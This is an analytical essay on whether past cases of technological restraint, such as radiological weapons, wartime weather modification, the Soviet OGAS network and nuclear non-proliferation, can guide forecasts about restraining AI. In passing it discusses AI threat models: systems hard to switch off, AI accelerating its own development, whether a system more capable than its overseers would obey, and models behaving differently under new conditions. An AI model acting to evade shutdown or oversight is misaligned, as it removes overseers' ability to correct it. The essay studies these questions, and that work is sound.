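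**Radiological weapons** scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In May 1941 an American government committee listed them first among three possible military uses of nuclear fission, ahead of submarine engines and bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed them. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020), three countries tested them repeatedly and then decided not to deploy them. As far as researchers know, no country has them today.

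The United States and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons for mostly practical reasons. In *Death Dust*, Kaplan interviewed Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, who studied the two programmes. They blame technical trouble with making and maintaining the weapons, a growing belief that chemical and nuclear weapons were more useful, and little fear of the other side's programme. The Americans had chosen tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity in about 115 days and so could not be stored for long. They also had no dedicated plant to produce it, because plutonium for bombs took priority. The Soviet programme faded once its senior supporters had gone, by 1958. The two governments later tried and failed to agree on a treaty against such weapons.

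States left a terrifying weapon out of their arsenals without a ban, but they had better weapons for the same purposes. They give up little by forgoing a technology that has a *substitute*, meaning another technology that does much the same job at a similar cost. We can infer little from this case about a technology that has none.

**Weather modification.** During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain and turn enemy supply routes to mud. Crews flew 1,435 missions, according to Historic Wings (2013). The New York Times exposed the operation on 3 July 1972, and the Air Force ended it two days later. The Federation of American Scientists records that the government renounced hostile climate modification that month, even if it became feasible in future. The Senate called for an international agreement in 1973.

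Maas writes that treaties ended the Vietnam-era programmes, but the last flight took place six years before the treaty against hostile environmental modification came into force, which UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* dates to 5 October 1978. Exposure, political embarrassment and the American troop withdrawal already under way are better explanations for the end of the operation. The treaty may still help to keep armies from starting again.

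How much the Air Force gave up is less certain. Historic Wings calls the programme extraordinarily successful, while We Are The Mighty's *That time the US weaponized the weather* reports that Pentagon officials doubted its effectiveness in 1972. Reade (2024) warns in *Perception-vs-Reality* that popular accounts of the operation often contain errors. If the rain made little difference, the Air Force had little reason to continue the programme once the public knew about it.

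In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a network of computers across the Soviet Union to manage the planned economy. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch 2008) traces how Party and government agencies debated and revised this and similar proposals. The Politburo considered OGAS on 1 October 1970, with Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, absent. The historian Benjamin Peters writes that OGAS was "neither fully rejected nor approved" (quoted in Danny Reviews' review of his book *How Not to Network a Nation*). Officials kept trying to build a national network until 1989 but never succeeded (MIT Press Bookstore's summary of the same book).

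Maas writes that a Soviet committee "pulled the plug" on OGAS, which makes the decision sound simpler than it was. Peters blames a bureaucracy in which agencies pursued their own interests and nobody could make them cooperate. OGAS shows that a state can fail to build something of great strategic value even when many of its best scientists want it. It fails the AI Impacts test because it does not show that anyone held back out of caution. Its failure also did not delay the internet, since the American forerunner, ARPANET, had gone online in 1969.

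### "Never" and "how often"

Writers who cite these cases usually want to support one of two conclusions, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

An *existence proof* refutes the claim that something never happens. One case is enough, but it must be a technology that would have worked, that somebody wanted badly, and that people deliberately gave up. Many inevitability claims are broad enough for one such case to refute them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often implied that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not think a pause was going to happen.

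One of Grace's examples is enough to answer anyone who doubts AI can be held back because they think scientists never pause promising research. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules early the next year. But a pause of a few months in biology doesn't answer the objection that AI in particular is too profitable to pause.

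Campaigners for restraint often need only one example to show that a dangerous technology can be held back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the international ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. The ban is fair evidence that governments can agree to prevent a dangerous new technology, but it doesn't show that they probably will.

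To estimate how often restraint works, a forecaster needs a sample that includes both failures and successes, found by a method that favours neither. Neither AI Impacts nor Maas built such a sample. AI Impacts finds cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picks a promising one to study. Maas collected technologies that had stalled, so his list is biased in the opposite direction from Suleyman's list of technologies that had spread.

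The choice of what to count matters just as much. When Grace writes that the world barely pursues any technologies, she is counting every machine anyone could make, including useless ones. Nearly all of these go undeveloped, but that is no evidence about AI. To estimate the chance that an attempt to restrain AI would succeed, a forecaster should count attempts to restrain technologies that somebody was keen to develop.

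*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates the chance of AI as capable as people by going through a series of steps, one of which is that nobody deliberately slows progress. To support a lower probability for that step, it mentions that Mesoamericans did not use the wheel, that the Chinese did not develop a phonetic alphabet and that Europeans do not put ice in their drinks. These examples show that people leave possible things undone, but they don't help anyone decide whether the chance of a deliberate slowdown is 10% or 50%.

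Maas goes a little further than showing that restraint is possible. He concludes that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than the parties' interests would suggest, and often better than people expected at the time. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how often restraint succeeds, which a list of successes can't establish.

### Unrecorded cases and cases that don't belong

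Maas replies to this kind of criticism that any list of technologies that were held back will be too short, because a selection effect makes restraint look rarer than it was. The dangerous weapons that armies built are well remembered, but technologies that nobody built tend to get only brief mentions, and some left no public record.

Radiological weapons support his point. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter attribute the lack of research on them to the programmes' short lives, historians' preoccupation with nuclear weapons, and the difficulty of getting Soviet documents. OGAS became easier to study once Soviet documents were available. Gilbey (2016) writes in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the Soviet collapse left behind vast stores of material about plans and political infighting that officials had hidden from the West. Maas's list might be missing some entries if the Soviet Union had survived.

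There is some evidence from AI as well. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined 91 cases of abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI incidents. Developers or users had dropped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. The true share dropped as proposals is probably higher, because systems that have harmed or angered people are more likely to make the news than ideas that managers reject in a meeting. The researchers also asked practitioners directly and got 12 cases of abandoned development from 28 responses.

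The opposite error is to count a technology as restrained when it simply worked badly or was expensive. For example, Maas writes that early electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The obvious objection is that they declined because their batteries were heavy, held little energy and took a long time to recharge, and a car with a short range is bad for touring whatever its image.

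The later history of electric cars supports the technical explanation for their decline more than the cultural one. By the 1920s the electric starter had made it unnecessary to crank petrol cars by hand, and electric cars still disappeared. They came back in large numbers only in the 2010s, when lithium-ion batteries had become much better and cheaper, though government subsidies helped too. Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply, with some justice, that the two causes are hard to separate. Early petrol cars took strength to crank, which helped give the electric car its feminine reputation, and manufacturers might have spent more on batteries if more buyers had cared about smoke and noise. I would still leave electric cars off a list of restrained technologies.

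Maas is aware of this problem and also warns of the opposite error. When a state gives up a promising weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked. Some cases that a sceptic dismisses as technical failures may therefore be examples of real restraint.

The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a researcher finds 20 technologies that people apparently held back and 30 that spread despite attempts to stop them. Restraint seems to have worked in 20 of 50 cases, or 40%. The researcher then learns that developers abandoned 14 of the 20 because they cost too much. Those 14 cases don't show whether restraint works, so the researcher excludes them, which leaves 6 successes in 36 cases, or 17%.

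If every success and every failure left a record, the success rate stays at 17%. But suppose all the failures left a record, because a technology that spreads is hard to miss, and only one in three successes did. The 6 recorded successes then represent 18, and the rate rises to 18 in 48, or 38%. If only one in six successes left a record, there were 36 successes and the rate is 55%.

Researchers can improve the first correction by reading archives, which often show why a programme ended. The second correction depends on cases that nobody has found, so its multiplier is largely a guess. The multiplier could even be too high, because small, failed attempts at restraint also go unrecorded. Someone who wants a high or low rate can get it by choosing the multiplier, so forecasters should set a range for the multiplier before calculating the rate.

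### Where AI differs from the restrained technologies

Even an accurate base rate would apply to AI only if AI resembled the technologies in the sample, and Maas concedes that it differs from them in several ways. Countries or institutions found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked the technology. Maas thought in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker in AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that have helped countries agree to ban weapons.

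The most serious difference is probably that AI development lacks an uncertain, unprofitable stretch. The sponsors of a nuclear-powered aircraft had to pay for years before they had anything useful, so a sceptical official could save money by cancelling the project. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. The level of public dislike is easier to change, and an accident could do so quickly.

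The economic stakes may also be higher for AI than for the technologies that were held back. Erdil and Besiroglu found no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay growth from earlier production technologies. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but see no good reason to be confident that it would do so for several decades. None of the technologies in Maas's essay promised to raise economic output tenfold. A supporter of restraint can answer that a ten-year delay might be enough to make AI safer, and there are more cases of delay than of permanent abandonment.

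AI Impacts raises two further difficulties. The first is that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but they may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a powerful AI from one that is updating a search engine. The second is that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If half the world's countries had refused to build nuclear power stations, they would have removed much of the risk, but the same restraint with AI might remove very little.

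## The view that no past technology is a fair comparison

Maas and AI Impacts treat such differences as reasons to trust the historical record less. Other writers think forecasters should not use the record at all, at least for the questions that matter most. Some object to the numbers people draw from past cases, some object to arguing by analogy, and others think AI isn't a tool in the sense that a loom or a reactor is.

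### No reference class for catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that nobody who puts a figure on the risk of human extinction from AI can justify that figure to a sceptic (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

One way to justify a probability estimate is to count outcomes in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. This works well when much the same process produced the past cases and the new one. A coin's past tosses, for example, are an excellent guide to its chance of landing heads next time. Car insurers can choose among several sets of accident data, and their estimates might vary by 20% as a result, which they can tolerate. Political events leave more room for choice. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have classed that as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal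 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They call the difference from the earlier examples "a matter of degree, not kind", so their position is milder than the claim that AI has no reference class.

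A theory can make up for a missing record of some rare events. Astronomers can use the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have recorded to estimate how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 0.38%.

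We can't decide whom to believe from those good records alone. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably who was better.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from Hájek's argument, and proposes asking whether evidence could correct a given number. In 1662 John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before age six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have exposed the mistake. Only the catastrophe itself could expose a mistaken estimate of extinction risk.

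Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes people better reasons than a guess for restricting their freedom. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. That seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that whoever wants the restrictions must justify them, but assigning the burden of proof this way doesn't reduce the danger.

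Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, which has never happened to humanity. People have tried to restrain technologies many times, sometimes successfully, so a forecaster can reject every extinction estimate and still count those attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use electricity and computers to predict how fast AI will spread, which is consistent with their argument. Another reader pointed out, however, that the risk of extinction is linked to whether people can restrain AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike while ignoring what people might do about it, but AI exists only because people build it. Any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI therefore depends on an unstated guess about how well people will control it.

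### What people call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, likes reference classes but wants people to stop saying "outside view". He had noticed people using the term when they were extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by feel, or reacting to talk of superintelligence as weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The research in favour of the outside view was about reference classes, so the shared name gave the other practices credibility that the research didn't justify. He suggested that people name the method they are using.

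Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubted that this would help. He expected people to go on as before and call it "reference class forecasting". His test was whether the new case differs from the old cases more than they differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. The outside view did well in experiments on cases that plainly belonged together, such as how late someone had bought Christmas presents in previous years. Good forecasters may also take a line that has been straight for twenty years and extend it by five. Yudkowsky contrasted both with picking five historical events that ended the same way and announcing that a sixth will too.

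Much of the argument about restraining AI resembles the five picked events. For example, all 24 of Suleyman's technologies spread. A forecaster can also pass Yudkowsky's test just by making the class more varied. Ploughs, telephones and electricity differ so much from one another that AI may be no more of an outlier than they are, but the base rate then averages over things with little in common.

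One reply to Yudkowsky is that his distinction is a matter of degree, because even in the Christmas presents example someone has to decide whether to count the last ten years or every year since they grew up. That is true, but the decision would probably change the forecast by only a few days. With AI, the choice of cases can change the forecast from "restraint nearly always fails" to "restraint often works".

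### Analogies that persuade without evidence

Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, distrusts analogies about AI even when they involve no numbers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, for offering parables where it needs evidence. The book's main chapter on why AI would develop alien goals includes a conversation of about 800 words between two extraterrestrials and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company. The reviewers found almost no research on real systems in that chapter.

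The central comparison in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is between training an AI and evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce people who enjoy ice cream, and they think the goals of a trained AI will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection can alter only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since children raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest usually grow up to condemn it too.

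This is a good way to challenge an analogy because it identifies a difference that could change the outcome. Comparing AI to a child instead has the same kind of weakness, since a child starts with a human brain and an AI does not.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example of arguing that governments should regulate AI because it may do more harm than good, as cigarettes may, and governments regulate those. It explains that the conclusion follows only if AI and cigarettes are alike in the ways that make regulation a good idea. Other similarities don't strengthen the argument. Even an accurate comparison can mislead. Critics of language models called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without regard to meaning. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) accepts this as literally true of how the models are trained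 to predict text, but argues that it misses much of what they can do.

Mechanize's three founders don't always meet this standard themselves. They argue that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, and that developers can do the same with AI. But aircraft makers could learn from a crash because it left almost all of humanity alive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that with superintelligence there would be only one try. The founders answer that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it is hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. That may be so, but the Microsoft comparison only illustrates such a stage and doesn't show that it will happen. The founders had also used an analogy a month earlier, when they compared humanity to a stream running into a valley.

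### A technology that acts and invents

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, doubts that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. Earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas, but the essay argues that AI imitates thinking itself and can act on even the vaguest requests. It accepts that AI may spread slowly at first, but treats this as a fact about institutions that reveals little about AI. It also warns against assuming that the next prediction of upheaval will be wrong because many earlier ones were. Taken to its limit, that argument would rule out any change larger than those already seen.

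*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that people can consult it as they would a junior colleague, without waiting for their employer to install anything. The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, when hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. This is a serious objection to using factory electrification as a guide to AI's spread, since no worker could rewire a factory alone.

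The group also expects AI to speed up its own development. Older technologies did this to a limited extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, but people did the inventing. That has begun to change. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that models from the AI company Anthropic had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. But when Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

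### Immunity to evidence

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay, objects that people who exempt AI from every comparison can never lose an argument. If a sceptic says that rulers controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any of those populations. If the sceptic says that humans and chimpanzees don't pursue a single goal relentlessly, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. If the sceptic says that a shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can improve, they reply that a smarter AI will get round the shortage. Each reply might be correct, but AI Policy Takes calls the underlying premise "self-sealing" because no observation could count against it, and blames it for the huge spread in well-informed people's estimates of the risk.

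The charge is fair against anyone who rejects every comparison on behalf of a system they haven't described, but much weaker against someone who names a particular difference and predicts what will follow from it. The essay says that current systems show no self-improvement, but METR's assessment has since suggested otherwise. People who expected AI to differ from earlier technologies in this respect made a prediction that could have failed, and the evidence so far favours it. Sceptics who rely on what usually happens have also been wrong about AI's abilities. Williams notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, a score it reached in July of that year.

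The essay's other main argument is that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so nobody should trust armchair predictions about a system without precedent. One reply, by an AI agent called Luci, points out that this applies equally to the prediction that AI will turn out like earlier technologies. If both predictions are poorly supported, the sensible response is wide uncertainty, which is usually a reason for caution when one of the possible errors is catastrophic.

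Barnett and colleagues likewise accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding an unfalsifiable theory, because the two can explain away any amount of good behaviour by today's AI. But a rival who expects later AI to be safe can't yet prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, because both sides expect today's AI to behave well.

### Where history still helps

Both sides tend to assume that a past technology must resemble AI in every way or not at all. AI may be the first technology that can act by itself and also another technology that governments build because they fear their rivals will build it first. Grace's model of a race works the same way whether the players are building bombs or AI. A diplomat who wants to know whether two governments that distrust each other will keep an agreement can learn from earlier agreements, even if none of them concerned AI.

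Autonomy could still affect the rivalry. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead may grow quickly, which would make cheating more tempting and leave inspectors less time to catch it. A forecaster should then estimate a lower chance of success for such agreements than the historical rate, but still use that rate as a starting point.

Questions about controllability therefore need sorting by what the answer depends on.

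| Question | Depends mainly on | How much past technologies help |
|---|---|---|
| Will rival governments agree to a limit and keep to it? | Governments | A good deal |
| Will companies obey costly safety rules? | Companies and regulators | A good deal |
| Can inspectors detect a forbidden training run? | Inspectors, and the hardware that training needs | Partly, since the signs to look for are new |
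| How quickly will people adopt AI? | Organisations, and how easily AI fits existing jobs | Partly |
| How far can AI speed up AI research? | The systems, and the supply of computing power | Little |
| Will a system more capable than its overseers follow instructions? | The systems | Very little |

A comparison that fails can still help with questions about institutions. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* observes that well-known national and international bodies receive disease reports, and that laboratories have safety standards that largely work when people follow them. It finds no international law against developing dangerous AI systems. The essay presents such contrasts as reasons to drop the analogy, but a government could also read them as a list of institutions and rules to create.

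History can also set bounds on a forecast even when nobody knows how AI systems will behave. Suppose, for illustration, that past agreements suggest a 40% chance that governments will impose and enforce a limit on AI. The chance that people stay in control is then at most 40% if control requires both an enforced limit and manageable systems, and at least 40% if either one is enough.

Timing partly determines which of these applies. Before anyone has built a dangerous system, delaying it depends on money, chips, inspectors and law, and hardly at all on how the system would behave. Once developers are running it, experiments are a better guide than the history of looms or reactors. Cosmos Institute suggests, for example, checking whether models that pass their safety tests behave differently when conditions change. It also notes that governments pay for pandemic preparations without first agreeing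 on the probability of the next pandemic.

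## Nuclear weapons: one case read as both success and failure

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though nine now have them. Mechanize's founders treat this history as evidence that people can't hold back a powerful technology. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, treats it as evidence that they can. Both sides accept nearly all the same facts but give weight to different ones.

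### The bomb as a failure of restraint

Mechanize's founders call nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology. In a passage Drago quotes, they argue that nuclear weapons have no substitute, and that this helps explain why many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent this.

The early history fits this reading well. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace found that his efforts had at best limited success, as Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. During the war, American officials who feared a Soviet bomb tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium ore, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein.

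In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a more ambitious plan to the United Nations. Countries would hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, which would also control the raw materials. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. Better terms might not have helped. Andrei Gromyko, who spoke for the Soviet Union in the negotiations, wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

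In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in 1950 at the earliest and would most likely have one by mid-1953. It tested one in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By 1986 the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*.

People who wanted to prevent the bomb from being built failed, and those who wanted only the United States to have it succeeded for four years. The second group had much the same aim as Parliament did when it banned the export of textile machines, and was no more successful than Parliament.

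### The bomb as a success

Robichaud compares nuclear weapons with other inventions of the 1940s, such as the jet engine, the microwave oven and the electronic computer. Nearly all of those spread throughout the world, but nuclear weapons did not. Still, countries as poor as Pakistan and North Korea eventually managed to build them. Robichaud's explanation for the limited spread is that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb.

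Few experts expected this. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it could. That base rate of 100% came from a handful of countries. Moeed Yusuf surveyed forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 and found that the overwhelming majority treated the spread of the bomb to more countries as inevitable.

The best-known warning came from President Kennedy, who feared in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that the number of nuclear powers might rise from four to ten by 1970 and to fifteen or twenty by 1975. The actual numbers were six and seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which tested a device in 1974 and called the test peaceful.

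The gap between 20 and seven is an unreliable measure of how well restraint worked, for two reasons. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. Governments signed a partial ban that August, so nobody found out whether he was right. His number may also have been too high from the start, in which case part of the gap is a forecasting error.

The secret study behind Kennedy's warning was more accurate than his round numbers. It named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them did, China and Israel by that date and India and South Africa later. The analysts missed Pakistan and North Korea.

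After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to build a bomb. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired one since. South Africa had dismantled its six warheads by 1991, and Scheinman (2021) describes it as the only country to have built nuclear weapons and given them up.

### How the counting unit changes the rate

Maas writes that governments began or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The lower figure matches the count in Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), which found that 31 countries had at least explored the possibility, 17 had launched a programme and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver.

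If ten of 31 countries acquired the bomb, 21 (68%) did not. With Maas's upper figure of 38 countries, 28 (74%) did not. Counting South Africa, which gave up its bomb, among the countries without one raises these shares to 71% and 76%. So roughly seven in ten programmes, if the word is used very loosely, left no lasting arsenal.

But exploring a possibility can mean little more than asking some physicists for a study. Of the 17 countries that launched a programme, only seven (41%) stopped short of a weapon. Even this share depends on judgement, as the James Martin Center's summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launched programmes, which would lower it to 38%.

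Not all seven countries chose to stop. Inspectors destroyed Iraq's programme after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War, and nobody yet knows how Iran's will end. Without these two, the share is five of 15, or 33%. Iraq belongs in the count if the question is whether other governments can stop a country's programme, but not if it is whether governments restrain themselves.

The range becomes much wider when the unit is something other than a programme.

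| What the forecaster counts | What happened | Share held back or given up |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | People built it | 0 of 1 |
| States that explored the bomb | 21 of 31 never acquired it | 68% |
| Programmes that states launched | 7 of 17 have not produced a weapon | 41% |
| States that built weapons | 1 of 10 gave them up | 10% |
| States that built or inherited weapons | 4 of 13 gave them up | 31% |
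| Warheads, compared with 1986 | The total fell from over 60,000 to 12,187 | About 80% |
| Years from 1946 to 2025, by use in war | Nobody used a nuclear weapon | 80 of 80 |
| Years from 1946 to 2025, by possession | At least one state had the bomb in every year | 0 of 80 |

The thirteen states that built or inherited weapons include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. Ukraine's stockpile was the third largest in the world, according to HCSS's *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (2025), though Ukraine did not have operational control of the weapons. In 1994 it agreed to hand them to Russia. A forecaster who counts programmes would miss Ukraine's decision, because Ukraine never launched one.

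Warhead numbers can be read as a success or a failure depending on the starting year. The total is about 80% below its 1986 peak but thousands of times higher than in 1945. The number of warheads is also a rough guide to the danger. Our World in Data estimates that the share of the world's urban land that a first strike could directly destroy peaked at more than 40% in the early 1980s and was nearly 7% in the most recent estimate.

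Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence than it seems. If each year were a separate trial, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in the next year at 1 in 82, or 1.2%, and would give only an even chance of getting through another 80 years without one being used. The years are not separate trials, however, because the same governments, weapons and alliances carry over from one to the next. Our World in Data counts more than a dozen occasions since 1945 when someone came close to using a nuclear weapon, so luck may explain part of the record.

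The fact that 41% of programmes stopped would be much less reassuring for AI if a single system could endanger everyone, as AI Impacts warns, because every developer would then have to stop. If three developers each had a 41% chance of stopping and decided independently, the chance that all three would stop would be 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41, or about 7%. If they decided together, the chance would be higher, but at most 41%.

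### Why so few states built the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapon makers usually raise that share to about 90%. Plutonium comes from reactors, and a special plant has to separate it from the spent fuel. Governments that want to stop a programme therefore know which equipment to look for. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters listed items that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections. The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still ran a black market in nuclear technology for years.

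The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the basic agreement, inspectors see only what a government declares, and in the 1990s the agency discovered that Iraq, North Korea and Romania had hidden nuclear work from it. It then drew up a stricter, voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol. Robichaud thinks a patient and careful cheater would still probably succeed.

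Inspections and export controls made nuclear weapons harder to get, and alliances gave some countries less reason to build their own. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. West Germany and Japan could therefore rely on American weapons. For them, an ally's arsenal was a fairly good substitute for their own, which weakens the claim that nuclear weapons are irreplaceable. But they never gave up nuclear protection, which weakens the success reading too. Five European countries still host about 100 American nuclear bombs, according to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*.

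Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and agreed to accept inspections. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty was weak at first. France and China refused to join, as did several countries with weapons programmes. It now has 191 signatories, though India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

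The civilian nuclear aid offered as part of the bargain may have helped nuclear weapons spread. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them.

Governments have also used sanctions and force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. But Robichaud suspects that the most important restraint was a growing belief, due in large part to the horror of Hiroshima, that respectable countries do not acquire the bomb. This is hard to test, because opinion, treaties and alliances all changed over the same decades. After China, most countries that built the bomb had dangerous enemies and no ally they fully trusted, which suggests that security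 mattered at least as much as opinion.

Deterrence helps to explain why nobody has used the bomb since 1945, but not why so few countries have it. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to strike first, so a threatened country has a reason to build a bomb. The Soviet test of 1949 looks like a failure if we count states with weapons, but it may have helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons later. Deterrence can't be the whole explanation, since the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none.

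### After New START and the war on Iran

Nuclear restraint has weakened in several respects since Robichaud wrote. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. For the first time in decades, no formal system monitors the two largest arsenals, as Wan, Tefera and colleagues point out in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They conclude from a database of past treaties that rivals accept inspection when they have some trust in each other and both feel very vulnerable.

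*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, though part of that increase reflects better information about Russia's forces. All nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year.

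Some countries without nuclear weapons are also changing their minds about them. Finland and Sweden had long supported nuclear disarmament, but Tytti Erasto, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told DW that their nuclear policy had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO.

Iran is the most urgent case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged violations to the UN Security Council. In November, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also said it was firmly committed to meeting its obligations once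 conditions allowed.

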